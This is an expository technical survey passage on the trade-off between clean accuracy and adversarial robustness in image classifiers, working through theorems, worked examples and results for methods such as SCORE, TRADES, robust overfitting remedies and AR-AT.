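Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace part of the trade-off to the loss that adversarial training minimises. A classifier normally outputs probabilities, and the true probabilities can differ slightly between similar images. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for an image x and 0.7 for some x′ within the budget. The usual robust loss compares the model's output at x′ with the true probability at x. It therefore penalises a perfect model, which outputs 0.7 at x′, and training pushes the model's output to change too little between nearby images.

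Their alternative, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), compares the output at x′ with the truth at x′:

usual robust error: E[ max over x′ of D( p(y|x), q(y|x′) ) ]

SCORE: E[ max over x′ of D( p(y|x′), q(y|x′) ) ]

Here p is the true probability, q is the model's, and D measures how far apart they are. Under SCORE a perfect model has zero error, so the most accurate model is also the most robust. In a test with a single input variable and 60,000 training examples, a small network trained with SCORE came close to the true probabilities, while one trained with the usual loss learned a different, smoother curve.

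Nobody knows p for real photographs, so Pang and colleagues cannot minimise SCORE directly. They use the triangle inequality to show that, if D is a true distance, SCORE differs from the usual robust error by at most C, the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering the usual error therefore improves SCORE at first, but lowering it below C makes SCORE worse. In the one-variable test, with C about 0.12, SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 training steps and then rose.

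Pang and colleagues recommend replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of difference between probabilities, with squared error. The gains were modest. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training with squared error and a cap on the loss raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to 82.8% and robust accuracy from 48.4% to 49.6%. Using squared error in TRADES, a training loss that penalises changes in the output under attack, raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.8% and robust accuracy from 49.1% to 49.6%. The 83.8% clean accuracy is about ten points below the 94.2% that Waseda and colleagues got from normal training of the same design. Pang and colleagues say that a trade-off remains when data are limited.

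The redefinition also doesn't change how robustness is measured. Robust accuracy depends only on the predicted labels, so the two definitions give the same result if the most likely label stays the same within the perturbation budget. The argument therefore shows that the training loss is flawed, but not that the measured trade-off is an illusion.

In the distribution studied by Tsipras and colleagues, an attack within the allowed budget changes the most likely label, because the attacked example looks like an ordinary member of the other class. If the most accurate classifier were scored against the most likely label of the altered input, it would count as perfectly robust and there would be no trade-off. This does little to resolve the problem if the label describes the object in the picture, because altering the pixels doesn't change the object.

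### Two theorems from October 2026

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare the decision boundaries of the most robust and the most accurate classifiers when the perturbation budget ε is small. The most accurate classifier's boundary runs where the two labels are equally likely. Within any bounded region, the two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart if the accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners. Neither label is much more likely than the other near the accurate boundary, so shifting it slightly sacrifices little clean accuracy.

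The result assumes that the classifier can take any shape and that one label becomes steadily more likely with distance from the boundary. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values and ε = 0.03, that factor is about 0.999, so the bound was almost uninformative. In the new result, the exponents of ε do not depend on d.

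The earlier theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers when they contrast it with their own. The two theorems are compatible because the earlier one applies only when the attacker's budget is large enough to swap the classes' weak features. If the attacker in the numerical example could shift features by only 0.01 instead of 0.06, a classifier that averages the weak features would still be 97.7% accurate under attack.

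It is unclear whether the perturbation budgets usually used for images are small in this sense. The constant in the bound for smooth boundaries grows in proportion to the number of input values, d, so the guaranteed distance could be larger than the full range of pixel values. The finite-data version of the theorem requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) training examples, which would be more than 10^7000 for CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.03.

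Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, identifies a family of distributions in which robustness reduces clean accuracy. Kumano studies the linear transformer, a simplified form of the network behind modern language models, which reads some labelled examples and then classifies a new input without changing its weights. In Kumano's tasks, the two classes are Gaussian clouds of the same shape, centred on opposite points μ and −μ.

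With unlimited data and enough layers, adversarial training gives the transformer the lowest robust error possible for any classifier. Its clean error is above the minimum whenever the perturbation budget is above zero and the features that separate the classes differ in noise level. If those features all have the same noise level, its clean error is also the lowest possible.

If feature i has mean μᵢ and variance λᵢ, the best weight for clean accuracy is μᵢ/λᵢ, which strongly favours features with little noise. The best weight for robust accuracy is μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the attack budget. Adding τ makes the weights more even, which helps because an attacker can exploit a very large weight. If every λᵢ is the same, adding τ shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so no decision changes.

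Take two features with mean 1, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 0.25, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.94:

| Ratio of weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 4, best for clean accuracy | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| 1 : 1.6, best for robust accuracy | 97.9% | 74.1% |

Both features are robust by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, since each still correlates positively with the label under attack. Accuracy and robustness conflict over how much weight each feature should have. With a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points, which agrees with the small-budget result of Morris and colleagues.

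Gaussian clouds overlap, so these distributions lack the separation that Yang and colleagues assume, as does the one that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers to tell pairs of image classes apart. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference no larger than the typical variation between training runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%.

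## Explanations from limited data, model choice and the training process

An accurate and robust classifier may exist even if current training methods fail to find it. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was far better on its training images than on new ones. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* reports a clearer case. Its adversarially trained network classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, with and without an attack, but was less accurate on clean test images than a normally trained network.

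A trade-off caused by limited data, or by a poor choice among the many models that fit the data, should disappear with more data or better training, unlike the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues built into their distribution.

### Robustness needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) stud ​ies two classes that form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. If the clouds don't overlap too much, a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. The number of examples needed for 99% robust accuracy against a fixed ℓ∞ budget grows roughly in proportion to √d. No learning algorithm can avoid this, because a few noisy examples are not enough to estimate the centres of the clouds with the necessary precision.

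For example, a linear classifier can use a single training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. If the data has 10,000 features, each with mean +1 or −1 depending on the class and a standard deviation of 5, clean accuracy is over 99.9% because the noise in the weights mostly cancels out on a new input. But an attacker who shifts each feature by 0.25 can cut accuracy to about 47%, because the effects of the shifts add up across all the weights, and noise makes the weights about four times as large on average. Averaging four training examples halves the noise and raises accuracy under the same attack to over 99.9%.

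Schmidt and colleagues also found that on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves that, for any size of training set, there are families of tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy.

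These results explain why robust accuracy is low, but not why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In the example with 10,000 features, averaging more examples improves both clean and robust accuracy, and with unlimited data the same classifier is best for both.

### Robust classifiers may have to be more complex

Nakkiran (2019) argues in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* that the trade-off may exist only among classifiers that are too simple. In one example, each feature equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and has the opposite sign otherwise. The attacker can shift every feature by 0.5, and a simple classifier adds up some of the features and takes the sign of the total.

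| Features added up | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| 40,000 | over 99.99% | practically 0% |

Using more features makes this classifier more accurate but easier to attack. A slightly more complex classifier avoids the problem by rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding them up. A shift of 0.5 cannot change a feature's sign, so rounding undoes the attack. With rounding, the classifier with 40,000 features has over 99.99% robust accuracy too.

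Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a fixed thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed to become robust on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

Rounding adds little complexity, but robustness can require far more. In another of Nakkiran's examples, one fragile feature reveals the label, while the remaining features determine it only through a function that takes exponential time to compute. A robust classifier has to compute that function because it can't rely on the fragile feature, as a normal classifier can.

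There is some evidence that trained networks are simpler than robustness requires. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), three small networks trained on an artificial two-class problem learned decision boundaries that were too simple to leave wide margins around the data. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training example was much more robust.

However, the CIFAR-10 network that fitted every attacked training image suggests that large networks are already complex enough. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because fitting 50,000 images and their altered versions is easier than correctly classifying every image that could occur and its altered versions.

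### How correct extra data can increase clean error

Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that, even with correct labels, these additions can increase error on unaltered inputs, and that this can happen even in linear regression without noise.

Take a model that predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ from three inputs, and suppose the true values of θ₁ and θ₂ are 1 and 0. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), which determines θ₃ but fits equally well with any θ₁ and θ₂. Training picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0).

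Adding the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, means the first two weights must add up to 1. Of all such pairs, (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest sum of squares, so training produces those weights.

The clean error is the average squared difference between the predicted and true outputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variances λ₁ and λ₂, it equals λ₁ × (error in θ₁)² + λ₂ × (error in θ₂)². The third weight is correct in both cases, so it adds no error.

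| Variances of x₁ and x₂ | Clean error without the extra example | Clean error with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1 | 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 × 1² + 1 × 0² = 1 | 1 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.5² = 0.5 |

The extra example halves the error in θ₁ but introduces an error in θ₂, which had been correct by chance. The new error matters little if both inputs vary equally, but a lot if the second varies much more than the first. With these true weights, the extra example does harm whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁.

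Raghunathan and colleagues' first theorem gives the general rule. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over all inputs, which in the example is a diagonal matrix of the variances. The original data leave part of the true weights unknown. Split this unknown part into v, which the extra examples reveal, and w, which remains unknown. Without the extra examples the model is missing v + w, so its clean error is (v + w)ᵀΣ(v + w). With them it is missing only w, and its clean error is wᵀΣw. Subtracting the two gives:

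clean error without extra data − clean error with extra data = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The first term is the benefit of learning v, and it is never negative. The second is negative if the errors from missing v and missing w had partly cancelled. In the example, v = (0.5, 0.5) and w = (0.5, −0.5), so their second components cancelled exactly. With variances 1 and 10, the formula gives 2.75 − 4.5 = −1.75, which matches the rise from 1 to 2.75. With equal variances, it gives 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, which matches the fall from 1 to 0.5.

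The theorem implies that extra data cannot increase clean error under any one of three conditions:

- Σ is the identity matrix, meaning that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. Training then minimises the same measure of size that determines the clean error.
- The original and extra examples together cover every direction, so that w = 0.
- There is only one extra example, and it is an eigenvector of Σ. In the three-input model, (1, 0, 0) would qualify. It would reveal θ₁ and reduce the clean error to 0.

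The second condition suggests that enough varied data would remove the harm. Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that robust self-training, which uses unlabelled data, removes it in linear regression. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks, where training also selects one of many solutions that fit the data, but by a rule that is much harder to describe. The theorem does show that adversarial training can increase clean error even without noisy labels or a conflict in the data.

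The same effect appears when fitting a curve. In an example from *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the true output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, so the true function looks like a staircase. An attacker can move an input slightly to either side of a whole number without changing the true output. The model is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces, and training penalises bending.

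With few examples, normal training produces a straight line. The line is nearly right at every whole number, even those missing from the training set, and slightly wrong just beside them. Adversarial training must flatten the curve around each training example, which creates a few steps but makes the overall slope less accurate. If the highest training example is at 3, a curve that is flat there may stay nearly flat and predict about 3 for an input of 10.

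The overall slope is like the input with variance 10 in the theorem. Errors in the slope add far more to the clean error than errors in the small steps do.

With 25,000 training examples instead of 40, the data include every whole number. Adversarial training then comes close to the true staircase and has a lower clean error than normal training. The problem is convex, so a poor local minimum cannot explain the harm at small sample sizes. If the true function is flat instead of a staircase, the robust curve is also the simplest one, and adversarial training helps even with few examples.

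### Does more data shrink the loss of accuracy?

Experiments on real images disagree about how the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy changes as the training set grows.

| Experiment | With few training images | With many training images |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, clearest on MNIST | Raises clean accuracy | Lowers clean accuracy |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Lowers clean accuracy most | Lowers clean accuracy less |
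| *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, MNIST | Raises clean accuracy | Makes almost no difference |

The disagreement about MNIST probably comes from how well training worked. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* attributes its better result to different starting weights, which made optimisation easier. Tsipras and colleagues' figures also suggest that much of the drop in clean accuracy they found was avoidable. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, adversarial training on the whole dataset lowered clean accuracy from 99.31% to 97.37%. Training on half clean and half attacked digits kept it at 99.17%, with almost the same robust accuracy (89.5% compared with 89.9%).

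The two groups agree that adversarial training on the full CIFAR-10 dataset lowers clean accuracy, but they disagree on whether the gap grows or shrinks as the training set approaches full size. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove that it can do either. In their simplest case, a classifier uses one feature. Multiplied by the label, this feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier can give the feature any weight from −1 to 1, and its loss is the negative of its score for the correct class.

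Normal training always gives the feature full weight, with the sign suggested by the sample average. Adversarial training does the same if the sample average is larger than the attack budget ε, and otherwise ignores the feature. From these rules, one can calculate how much higher the average clean loss is after adversarial training:

| Training examples | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
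| 16 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 1,600 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With one training example, normal training often gets the sign wrong, so ignoring the feature does little harm. With more data, normal training becomes reliable while adversarial training still often ignores the feature, so the gap grows. With ε = 0.9, the sample average eventually stays above ε, adversarial training uses the feature too, and the gap closes. With ε = 1.1, adversarial training almost always ends up ignoring the feature, so the gap keeps growing.

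Tsipras and colleagues may therefore have seen the rising part of such a curve, while Raghunathan and colleagues saw the falling part. But both took their training sets from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, so this explanation works only if differences in their networks, budgets or training settings moved the peak. The model also cannot explain why adversarial training sometimes helps when data are scarce, since its gap is never negative. The curve-fitting example with a flat true function can, because robustness makes the right answer simpler in that case.

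Raghunathan and colleagues find that the gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks as training data increases, and infer that the trade-off could disappear with unlimited data. Their results are good evidence that a shortage of data causes part of the trade-off, but the gap may not fall to zero. Real images probably contain some features that are stronger than the attack and others that are weaker. With enough data, adversarial training could use the stronger features but would still have to ignore the weaker ones, so the gap could shrink and then level off.

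Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) prove in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that more data can even increase the clean error of the adversarially trained model itself. In a similar Gaussian model, more data always lowers clean error if the attack used in training is weak. With a stronger attack, clean error falls, rises and then falls again as data is added. Once ε reaches the strength of the features, clean error eventually keeps rising. Their experiments used simple models such as support vector machines and linear regression, so it's unclear whether this happens in deep networks.

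### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also make a network less robust late in training, which is a separate problem from any conflict between the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. Its robust error on test images fell to a low of 43.2% soon after they reduced the learning rate at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4%, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table compares each network at its most robust point with the same network at the end of training, under ℓ∞ attacks.

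| Dataset | Robust error, best → final | Clean error at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% → 45.6% | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% → 51.4% | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% → 78.6% | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% → 85.5% | 37.0% → 50.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, robust accuracy fell by 7 to 8 percentage points in the later epochs, while clean accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points. On ImageNet, both got worse. That result is less certain because Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had released, and its final error varied widely from epoch to epoch.

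The simplest remedy is to stop training early. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, choosing the stopping point with 1,000 held-out training images gave a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when choosing it on the test set. When used alone, penalties on large weights and two common ways of altering training images did no better than early stopping. Larger networks were more robust at their best point in training, but still overfitted.

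Stopping early also changes how methods compare. The published robust error of TRADES on CIFAR-10, 43.4%, came from a network saved early in training. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain adversarial training early too, its robust error was 43.2%, so much of the apparent advantage of TRADES in robust accuracy came from early stopping.

Robust overfitting explains little of the loss in clean accuracy. When the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was at its most robust, its clean error was already 13.9%, nearly three times the 4.8% of the normally trained network in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*.

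### Hard training examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, link robust overfitting to training images that are hard to classify. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by how often networks misclassified them during training. Robust training accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to rise at epoch 100, just as robust accuracy on the test set began to fall, while accuracy on the 10,000 easiest barely changed.

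They then repeated adversarial training without some of these images:

| Training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

The hard images therefore raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can only memorise them. A network trained on the 5,000 hardest images classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while a network not trained on them classified none correctly. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the researchers had selected these images for being difficult to classify.

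A network trained normally on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.6% clean accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the 78.5% it reached with the 10,000 easiest. The hard images must therefore contain patterns that generalise, so they cannot be mostly mislabelled or meaningless. Adversarial training on the same hard images gave only 19.9% clean and 8.7% robust accuracy, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Adversarial training on the easy images gave 61.6% and 39.6%.

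The simplest explanation is that the useful patterns in the hard images are mostly the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Lee and colleagues build a mathematical model on this assumption and prove that, in the model, adding hard examples always lowers robust accuracy. The proof depends heavily on the assumption, so the experiments are the stronger evidence. If the explanation is right, overfitting and the conflict in the data are connected, because adversarial training memorises the images whose useful patterns an attacker can change.

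Lee and colleagues' remedy is to keep the hard images but soften their labels, so that the harder the image, the less probability its training target gives to the correct class. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03%, while clean accuracy hardly changed, from 87.19% to 87.13%. The method therefore improved robustness but did not recover the clean accuracy already lost to adversarial training.

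## TRADES and other training losses that balance the two aims

Plain adversarial training has no loss term for unaltered inputs. TRADES, the best-known alternative, includes one, and a weight that sets how much robustness counts relative to clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived the TRADES loss in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by splitting robust error into two parts and finding an upper bound for each.

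### Clean error and boundary error

A model can fail on an attacked input in two ways. It may already misclassify the unaltered input, or it may classify that input correctly but change its answer under some alteration within the perturbation budget. In the second case the input lies within ε of the decision boundary, and Zhang and colleagues call the share of such inputs the boundary error. No input belongs to both groups, so:

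robust error = clean error + boundary error

In the TRADES paper, one CIFAR-10 network trained with a low weight on robustness had a clean error of 11.4% and a boundary error of 39.5%, for a total of 50.9%. With a weight six times as high, the errors were 15.1% and 28.3%, for a total of 43.4%. The higher weight raised clean error by 3.7 points and lowered boundary error by 11.2 points.

Sometimes one part can only fall if the other rises. In an example from the same paper, the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between strips of width ε, so ε = 0.1 gives ten strips. A classifier that follows the strips has no clean error, but every input is within 0.1 of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has no boundary error, and its clean and robust errors are both 50%. As in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the conflict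 arises because an allowed alteration can turn an input into a typical member of the other class.

### From the two errors to a training loss

Both errors are counts of mistakes, so they change in jumps as the weights change and have no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced each error with a smooth upper bound.

With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a model can predict the class from the sign of a score f(x). Let φ be a decreasing, non-negative loss that is at least 1 at zero, such as the logistic loss log₂(1 + e^(−a)). If an input x counts towards the boundary error, some x′ within the budget has a score of the opposite sign, so f(x)f(x′) is zero or negative and φ(f(x)f(x′)) is at least 1. For every other input, φ is at least 0. The boundary error is therefore no larger than the average over inputs of the largest φ(f(x)f(x′)) for any x′ within the budget. This remains true if the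 product is first divided by any positive number λ.

The clean error needs a standard result about "calibrated" losses, a group that includes the logistic loss. For these, a model whose average loss is close to the minimum also has a clean error close to the minimum. A function ψ, which depends on the loss, converts one gap into the other. Adding the two parts gives:

robust error − lowest possible clean error ≤ ψ⁻¹( R(f) − R* ) + E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x) f(x′) / λ ) ]

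Here R(f) is the model's average loss φ(f(x)y) on clean inputs, and R* is the lowest possible value of R(f). Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that its two sides are almost equal for some distributions. The bound can still be loose for photographs.

To get a practical loss, they dropped ψ⁻¹, moved from two classes to many and approximated the maximum with PGD. These are heuristic steps, so the bound motivates the method but guarantees nothing about a trained network. In the form most people use, the loss is:

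CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities. The weight β is 1/λ. Zhang and colleagues write the penalty with a general calibrated loss, while Raghunathan and colleagues use the KL divergence. A cross-entropy penalty equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the clean output, so the same alteration of the input maximizes both.

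The penalty compares two outputs and needs no label, so it works on unlabelled images. It also works on numerical outputs if a distance replaces the divergence. RobustTraj, a method for trajectory forecasting, includes a related penalty.

### A numerical example

Suppose three two-class models give the right class different probabilities before and after an attack. The last column shows the loss in plain adversarial training, which depends only on the model's output for the attacked input.

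| Probability of the right class, clean → attacked | Clean loss | KL penalty | TRADES, β = 1 | TRADES, β = 6 | Plain adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.46 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 → 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

For the first model, the clean loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and the penalty is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23.

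With β = 1, the confident first model has the lowest loss. With β = 6, the second model has the lowest loss, although its output under attack is no better than the first model's and its clean output is worse. The first model then has a higher loss than the third, which is wrong with or without an attack. When β is high, making clean predictions worse can therefore reduce the loss. Plain adversarial training gives the first two models the same loss.

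### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.031 and ten attack steps of 0.007. Each update runs as follows:

1. Compute the class probabilities for a batch of 128 clean images.
2. Add random noise of about 0.001 to each pixel. The KL divergence is zero at the clean image and cannot be lower, so its gradient there is zero and the attack would not move without this push.
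3. Take ten PGD steps that increase the KL divergence between the clean and altered outputs.
4. Add the clean loss to β times the divergence, and update the weights to reduce the sum.

Unlike the attack in plain adversarial training, this one searches for the largest change in the output, whether or not the original output was correct.

### The effect of β

In the original experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, changing β traded clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, which was a common test in 2019 but is weak by today's standards.

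| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 1 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same range of β lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%.

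The best-known TRADES result comes from a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, which reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy with β = 6. TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions. When Waseda and colleagues retrained the same design with the default settings and tested it with AutoAttack, it had 84.3% clean and 51.8% robust accuracy, compared with 86.1% and 46.3% for their plain adversarially trained network. Robust overfitting may explain part of the difference between these two networks, as it did in the comparison by Rice and colleagues.

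Changing β in TRADES moves the result along a curve of clean accuracy against robust accuracy. A better method must have higher clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy. Reporting one clean accuracy and one robust accuracy is rarely enough to show this, because a method with higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than TRADES may only match TRADES with a smaller β.

### Conflicting gradients

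Two losses conflict when a step that lowers one raises the other, which happens when their gradients with respect to the weights have a negative dot product. Waseda and colleagues measured this in image classifiers trained with an "invariance" penalty, which encourages a network to keep its internal features the same under attack. The gradients of the classification loss and the penalty were almost unrelated on average, but they pointed in opposing directions for over 40% of the parameters. TRADES, which compares outputs instead of features, showed the same conflict in many layers.

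Their explanation is that training can narrow the gap between clean and attacked features in two ways. It can pull the attacked features towards the clean ones, which is the purpose of the penalty, or it can pull the clean features towards the attacked ones, which damages the clean features. The numerical example above shows the second effect in outputs, where lowering the clean prediction from 0.9 to 0.7 reduced the penalty without improving the attacked prediction.

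The remedy is a "stop-gradient", which treats the clean features as fixed when computing the penalty's gradient, so that the penalty adjusts only the attacked features. Waseda and colleagues also changed batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values using the mean and spread of the current batch. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, so a shared layer may work poorly for both. Waseda and colleagues therefore gave each kind its own normalisation layers during training and used only the layers for attacked images afterwards.

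The table shows both changes for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so higher values mean less conflict.

| Stop-gradient | Separate normalisation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| Yes | No | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
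| No | Yes | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| Yes | Yes | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |

The stop-gradient removed most of the conflict, but on its own it made both accuracies slightly worse. It improved both in only two of the four combinations of network and dataset that Waseda and colleagues tried. They think this is because the stop-gradient weakens the penalty, so clean and attacked features drift further apart and fit the shared normalisation layers even less well. Gradient conflict is a poor predictor of the trade-off, since the network with the least conflict was the worst of the four.

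The normalisation layers have a surprisingly large effect. When Waseda and colleagues switched a trained network to the normalisation layers for clean images and kept all its other weights the same, its clean accuracy rose from 87.9% to 92.8%, but its accuracy under PGD fell from 52.1% to 2.0%.

The full method, AR-AT, also adds a small network that predicts the clean features from the attacked ones, and applies the penalty in several layers. The next table compares AR-AT with earlier methods on a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. One of these, LBGAT, trains the robust network to match the outputs that a separate, normally trained network gives on clean images.

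| Method | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | CIFAR-100, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.8% / 42.4% | 55.8% / 19.5% |
| TRADES | 81.3% / 48.5% | 54.7% / 23.6% |
| LBGAT | 85.0% / 48.9% | 65.9% / 23.2% |
| AR-AT | 87.8% / 49.0% | 67.5% / 23.4% |

AR-AT has about the same robust accuracy as TRADES, but its clean accuracy is 6.6 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 12.8 points higher on CIFAR-100. Adding the stop-gradient, separate normalisation and a classification loss on attacked images to TRADES raised its CIFAR-10 clean accuracy from 81.3% to 85.6% and left robust accuracy at 48.6%, almost the same result as LBGAT's. A separate teacher network may therefore help mainly because it provides clean outputs that the penalty cannot degrade.

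Waseda and colleagues found better evidence of a shifted trade-off curve when they compared several training budgets for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. The competing method is TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

| Method and training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES with AWP, 4/255 | 89.4% | 50.7% |
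| TRADES with AWP, 5/255 | 87.8% | 52.6% |
| TRADES with AWP, 8/255 | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| AR-AT, 8/255 | 90.8% | 51.2% |
| AR-AT, 9/255 | 89.8% | 52.6% |

At 52.6% robust accuracy, AR-AT is two points more accurate on clean images, a real gain but much smaller than its advantage over unmodified TRADES. The gain also covers only part of the curve. The most robust method in their wider comparison, another TRADES variant, reached 57.1% robust accuracy with 86.1% clean accuracy, and AR-AT has no result at that level of robustness. Even at its most accurate, AR-AT is about 4.5 points below the 95.3% that Zhang and colleagues got from normal training of the same design.

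### Changing the direction of each update

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, look at a different pair of gradients: g_c, from the loss on clean images, and g_a, from the loss on attacked ones. They measure conflict as

μ = ‖g_c‖ ‖g_a‖ (1 − cos(g_c, g_a))

and prove that it grows at most with the square of the perturbation budget. The proof uses the fact that μ can never exceed half the squared distance between the two gradients, and for small attacks this distance is roughly proportional to the size of the alteration. An upper limit does not show that conflict actually grows, but in their test with a simple digit classifier it did, almost quadratically.

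The method replaces the weighted average of the clean gradient g_c and the adversarial gradient g_a with a rule based on the angle between them. If the cosine of that angle is above a threshold γ, the update uses only g_c. Otherwise, the method adds just enough of g_c to g_a to raise the cosine between the sum and g_c to γ.

For example, if g_c = (1, 0), g_a = (−0.6, 0.8) and γ = 0.8, the cosine is −0.6, so the rule applies and adds 1.67 times g_c to g_a, which gives (1.07, 0.8). This direction is perpendicular to g_a, so a small step along it lowers the clean loss and leaves the adversarial loss unchanged. The plain average, (0.2, 0.4), would have lowered both. If the conflict were any stronger, the rule would raise the adversarial loss. The rule therefore strongly favours clean accuracy, which Xue and colleagues say they prioritise.

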